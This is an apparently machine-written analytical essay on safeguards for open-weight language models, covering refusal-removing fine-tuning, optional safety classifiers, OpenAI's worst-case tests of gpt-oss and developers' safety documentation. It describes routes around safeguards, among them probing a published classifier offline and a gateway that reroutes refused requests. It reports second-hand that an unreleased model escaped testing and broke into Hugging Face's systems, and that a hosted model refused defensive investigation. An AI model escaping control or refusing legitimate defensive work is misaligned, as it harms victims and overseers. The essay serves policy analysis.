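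Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored, because the largest ones are expensive to run and some users rent access to them instead. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark Open model* (2026), it can run on two Apple desktop computers with up to a terabyte of memory between them, but several companies also rent out access to it. These hosts could screen requests as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but they have little reason to be strict, since a customer can switch to another host and use the same model. Cisco's security research group, Talos, recommends such services to security teams partly because some add no refusals of their own.

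Safeguards inside the weights last only slightly longer. Developers often report that tamper-resistant training withstands thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attack these methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and methods that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Data filtering lasts longer, but it is also easy to reverse.

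An attacker doesn't even need to do the fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. In their 2025 opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone. One skilled person can remove an open-weight model's refusals for everybody, whereas the developer of a hosted model can often block a jailbreak for all users after learning of it.

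### Classifiers that users may leave out

A publisher can respond by moving safeguards into the weights, by supplying a classifier that users may run or ignore, or by doing little. The classifier is the closest substitute for what developers who host their own models do.

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, a language model with 7 billion weights fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories. OpenAI followed Meta's example in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy written by whoever runs it and reasons about whether a text breaks that policy, so a company can change its rules without retraining anything. Casper and colleagues mention similar companions to open models from Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and NVIDIA (NemoGuard).

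These classifiers help honest companies. A bank that builds a customer service chatbot on an open model wants the chatbot to decline requests for malware, and a free classifier saves the bank from developing its own. They don't stop attackers, who can even test prompts against a published classifier on their own computers until one gets through, without risking an account ban. That could weaken the protection of any service that uses the same classifier unchanged.

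The publisher pays to develop an optional classifier but doesn't have to run it or deal with customers it wrongly blocks. Such classifiers are therefore weak evidence of how much a publisher will give up for safety.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to remove refusals or increase harm, and that OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access after release. It says companies may need to add their own safeguards to match the protection around OpenAI's hosted products.

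Two of OpenAI's measures changed the weights. It trained the models to refuse, using deliberative alignment, and it filtered harmful material out of the training data, especially on hazardous biology. It reused the filters from GPT-4o, so it had already applied at least some filtering to a hosted model, which it could also protect with classifiers. This counts against the idea that developers of hosted models rely entirely on external safeguards to control dangerous knowledge.

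OpenAI also tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did what an attacker might do with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

First they removed the refusals by training the model further and rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its ability on tests such as GPQA. Next they trained one version to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser. The training material included published question sets, as well as laboratory instructions in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained a separate version on 264 hacking challenges.

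The version of gpt-oss retrained for biology beat the human experts' score on questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, where the published version had scored zero because it refused to answer. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. The researchers compared it with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three.

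Cyber training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every model failed the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because gpt-oss had never refused any of the cyber tests.

As an extra precaution, OpenAI had cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets to about half their size. It had not done this for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues also removed refusals from both models and found that they did about equally well in biology. Halving the data therefore seems to have reduced the model's ability very little and provided little protection, though the two models may have differed in other ways. This doesn't contradict the stronger results in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed nearly all the relevant text.

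OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish gpt-oss. The test assumed that the safeguards would fail. OpenAI reasoned that gpt-oss was too weak to cause severe harm even without them, and that other open models were already nearly as capable.

Both parts of that reasoning have limits. Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing models the same hostile fine-tuning, so they probably underestimated those models. They also did not test whether an attacker could gain more by training gpt-oss on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They warn against judging each release only by what it adds. If every new open model scored two points above the best existing one, each release would look harmless, but ten in a row would add 20 points.

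The argument from weakness also stops holding as models improve. OpenAI began treating a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology in July 2025. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models lag the best private ones by 6 to 12 months. If that held for biology, open models would have reached the same level between January and July 2026. The estimates are only a rough guide because they cover general ability, but a publisher in late 2026 can't assume that OpenAI's conclusion still applies.

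### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta published two open-weight models in its Muse series in 2026. Muse Glimmer, released in August, has 30 billion weights and can run on a good home computer. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, "strongly" recommends using the model inside a larger system with additional guardrails. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Glimmer together with filters on prompts and responses, so those results apply to the filtered system and not to the model run alone.

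Meta rates Glimmer's risk as moderate or lower in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in loss of control. It tested the model on biology but inferred the other two ratings because Glimmer is weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which has the same ratings. That inference is reasonable for Glimmer as published but less convincing for a version that someone has fine-tuned for hacking. However, the small gains from OpenAI's cyber training suggest that such a version might not be much better at hacking.

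Muse Spark Open followed on October 15. Mint reports that Meta gave it extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models and run them independently. This reason is a little odd, since modification can also undo such training, but the training may be the only safeguard for the many users who will run the model unmodified and without a classifier.

### What other developers report

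Casper and colleagues surveyed the documentation of ten popular language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. They looked for five kinds of safeguard: careful selection of training data, training that resists tampering, tests on tampered versions, gradual release, and ways to trace copies of a model. The table shows how much each organisation wrote about selecting data for safety.

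| Developer | Model | Country | Safety-related data selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | United States | Dedicated section |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | United States | One paragraph |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano | United States | One paragraph |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | United States | One paragraph |
| Google | Gemma 3 | United States | One to three sentences |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | China | One to three sentences |
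| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | China | No mention |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | China | No mention |
| GSAI-ML | LLaDA-8B | China | No mention |
| LG AI Research | EXAONE Deep | South Korea | No mention |

Only OpenAI reported tests on tampered versions. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, gradual release or tracing. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, and some of the passages they counted are about safety fine-tuning rather than filtering. The survey also leaves out ordinary refusal training, so a model with no safeguards mentioned in its row may still refuse some requests.

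The survey ends in October 2025, before the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 4, so what DeepSeek and Z.ai left out of their 2025 documentation is weak evidence about their later models. Cisco Talos describes Kimi K3 and the slightly older GLM-5.2 as having far fewer restrictions than Western hosted models, but gives no measurements. The most direct 2026 comparison comes from Meta, which included Kimi K3 when it tested Glimmer's knowledge of biology. Kimi K3 scored 48% and Glimmer 37% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, so an omitted safeguard would probably matter more in Kimi K3.

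Popularity doesn't seem to make developers document their models more thoroughly. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly its developer documented it. The use of safety terms depended more on which company made the model. If users chose models for their safety documentation, the popular models should have had more of it.

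Publishers of biological models have been more willing to filter training data. Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a DNA model, without data from viruses that infect animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells, and the publishers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering the preferred safeguard for such models. Filtering brings only costs and sits in the weights, but those costs fall mainly on virologists, and for ESM3-open it barely affected predictions about other proteins.

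### Convenience or demand

The best evidence comes from companies that both host and publish models, because comparing one company's models holds the company and its country constant. OpenAI halved some biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public. In both cases, the company couldn't enforce external safeguards on the published model and built somewhat more safety into its weights, as the enforceability explanation predicts.

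These were modest steps, though. Halving the data had no visible effect on ability, and both companies already used refusal training. The steps show that a publisher will accept a safeguard in the weights when it has little downside, which suggests that hosted developers could do the same and have other reasons for relying on classifiers. Neither step shows that anyone would accept a large loss of ability.

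It is harder to tell why publishers leave out tamper-resistant training. They may care little about determined attackers, but even a publisher that cared a great deal might reasonably leave it out, because the known methods fail quickly or damage the model. Casper and colleagues add that private companies have limited incentives to develop better ones. Filtering works better than the alternatives, and data selection is also what publishers most often report, so effectiveness may explain publishers' choices as well as demand does.

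Comparisons between companies have more serious problems:

- All five American developers in the survey mention data selection and only one of the five Asian developers does, but these groups also differ in laws, customers and habits of disclosure.
- A company the size of Google can spare a team for filtering or hostile fine-tuning more easily than a university group such as GSAI-ML can.
- A weak model needs less protection, so a missing safeguard can reflect low ability instead of indifference.
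- Companies may hold back the models they consider most dangerous, which leaves mostly models that seemed to need few safeguards.

Documentation is also an imperfect measure of safety work. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* says that the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks. A developer could therefore filter its data carefully but have little legal reason to describe how it did so.

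Meta could provide a much better test by publishing Muse Spark's scores before and after the extra safety training, including how often each version refuses harmless requests. Differences in country, company size and starting ability would not affect this comparison, so it would show how much ability Meta gave up because it could not count on a classifier.

### Safeguards as a reason to keep weights private

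So far, private weights have made external safeguards possible. Relying on safeguards such as classifiers can also lead a company to keep its weights private, because publishing them would remove much of its protection. Each time a developer chooses a classifier over a change to the weights, it has one more reason not to publish. For example, if the weights that Claude Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5 were published, refusal training would be the only protection left.

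TechCentral.ie, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology "for reasons related to security and performance" and is keeping a stronger model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Commercial motives would lead to the same decision. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) links Meta's earlier turn towards closed models to its falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

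Developers have options between hosting a model and publishing its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of release, in which developers publish models that pass concrete safety tests and withhold those that can't be released safely. A developer could also keep a few of the model's layers on its own servers, so that users run the rest but can't produce an answer without the server. According to Casper and colleagues, this is slow because the user's computer has to contact the server for every token, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers if they are a small part of the model.

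Critics of hosted guardrails object that they hide a dangerous capability without removing it, so a bypass or a theft of the weights could expose it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. Security professionals also complain that hosted models can refuse to help with defensive work. According to a second-hand account by Cisco Talos, an unreleased OpenAI model being tested without its guardrails escaped in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face asked a hosted model to help investigate, the model refused, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2. It is unclear from the account whether training or a classifier caused the refusal.

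This incident supports the critics' premise better than their remedy. A capability that had been behind guardrails did cause harm once the guardrails were off, but publishing the weights wouldn't have removed the capability either. The premise is an argument for removing dangerous knowledge from the weights, which open and hosted developers could both do. The case for openness rests more on other benefits, such as independent research and less concentrated power.

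Defenders of hosting reply that only a hosted service allows monitoring, bans and quick repairs. The repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic did depend on hosting. But this protection is worth less if an attacker can get similar help elsewhere. Cisco Talos argues that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, and that attackers can choose one that doesn't refuse.

One of the paper's suggestions for defenders is a gateway that detects when a hosted model refuses a request and sends that request to an unrestricted model that the company controls. This is the reverse of Anthropic's fallback, and it would let the network engineer keep working when a classifier wrongly flags her request. An attacker could build the same gateway, and would then lose only the difference in ability between the hosted model and the best open one when the hosted model's guardrail blocks a request.
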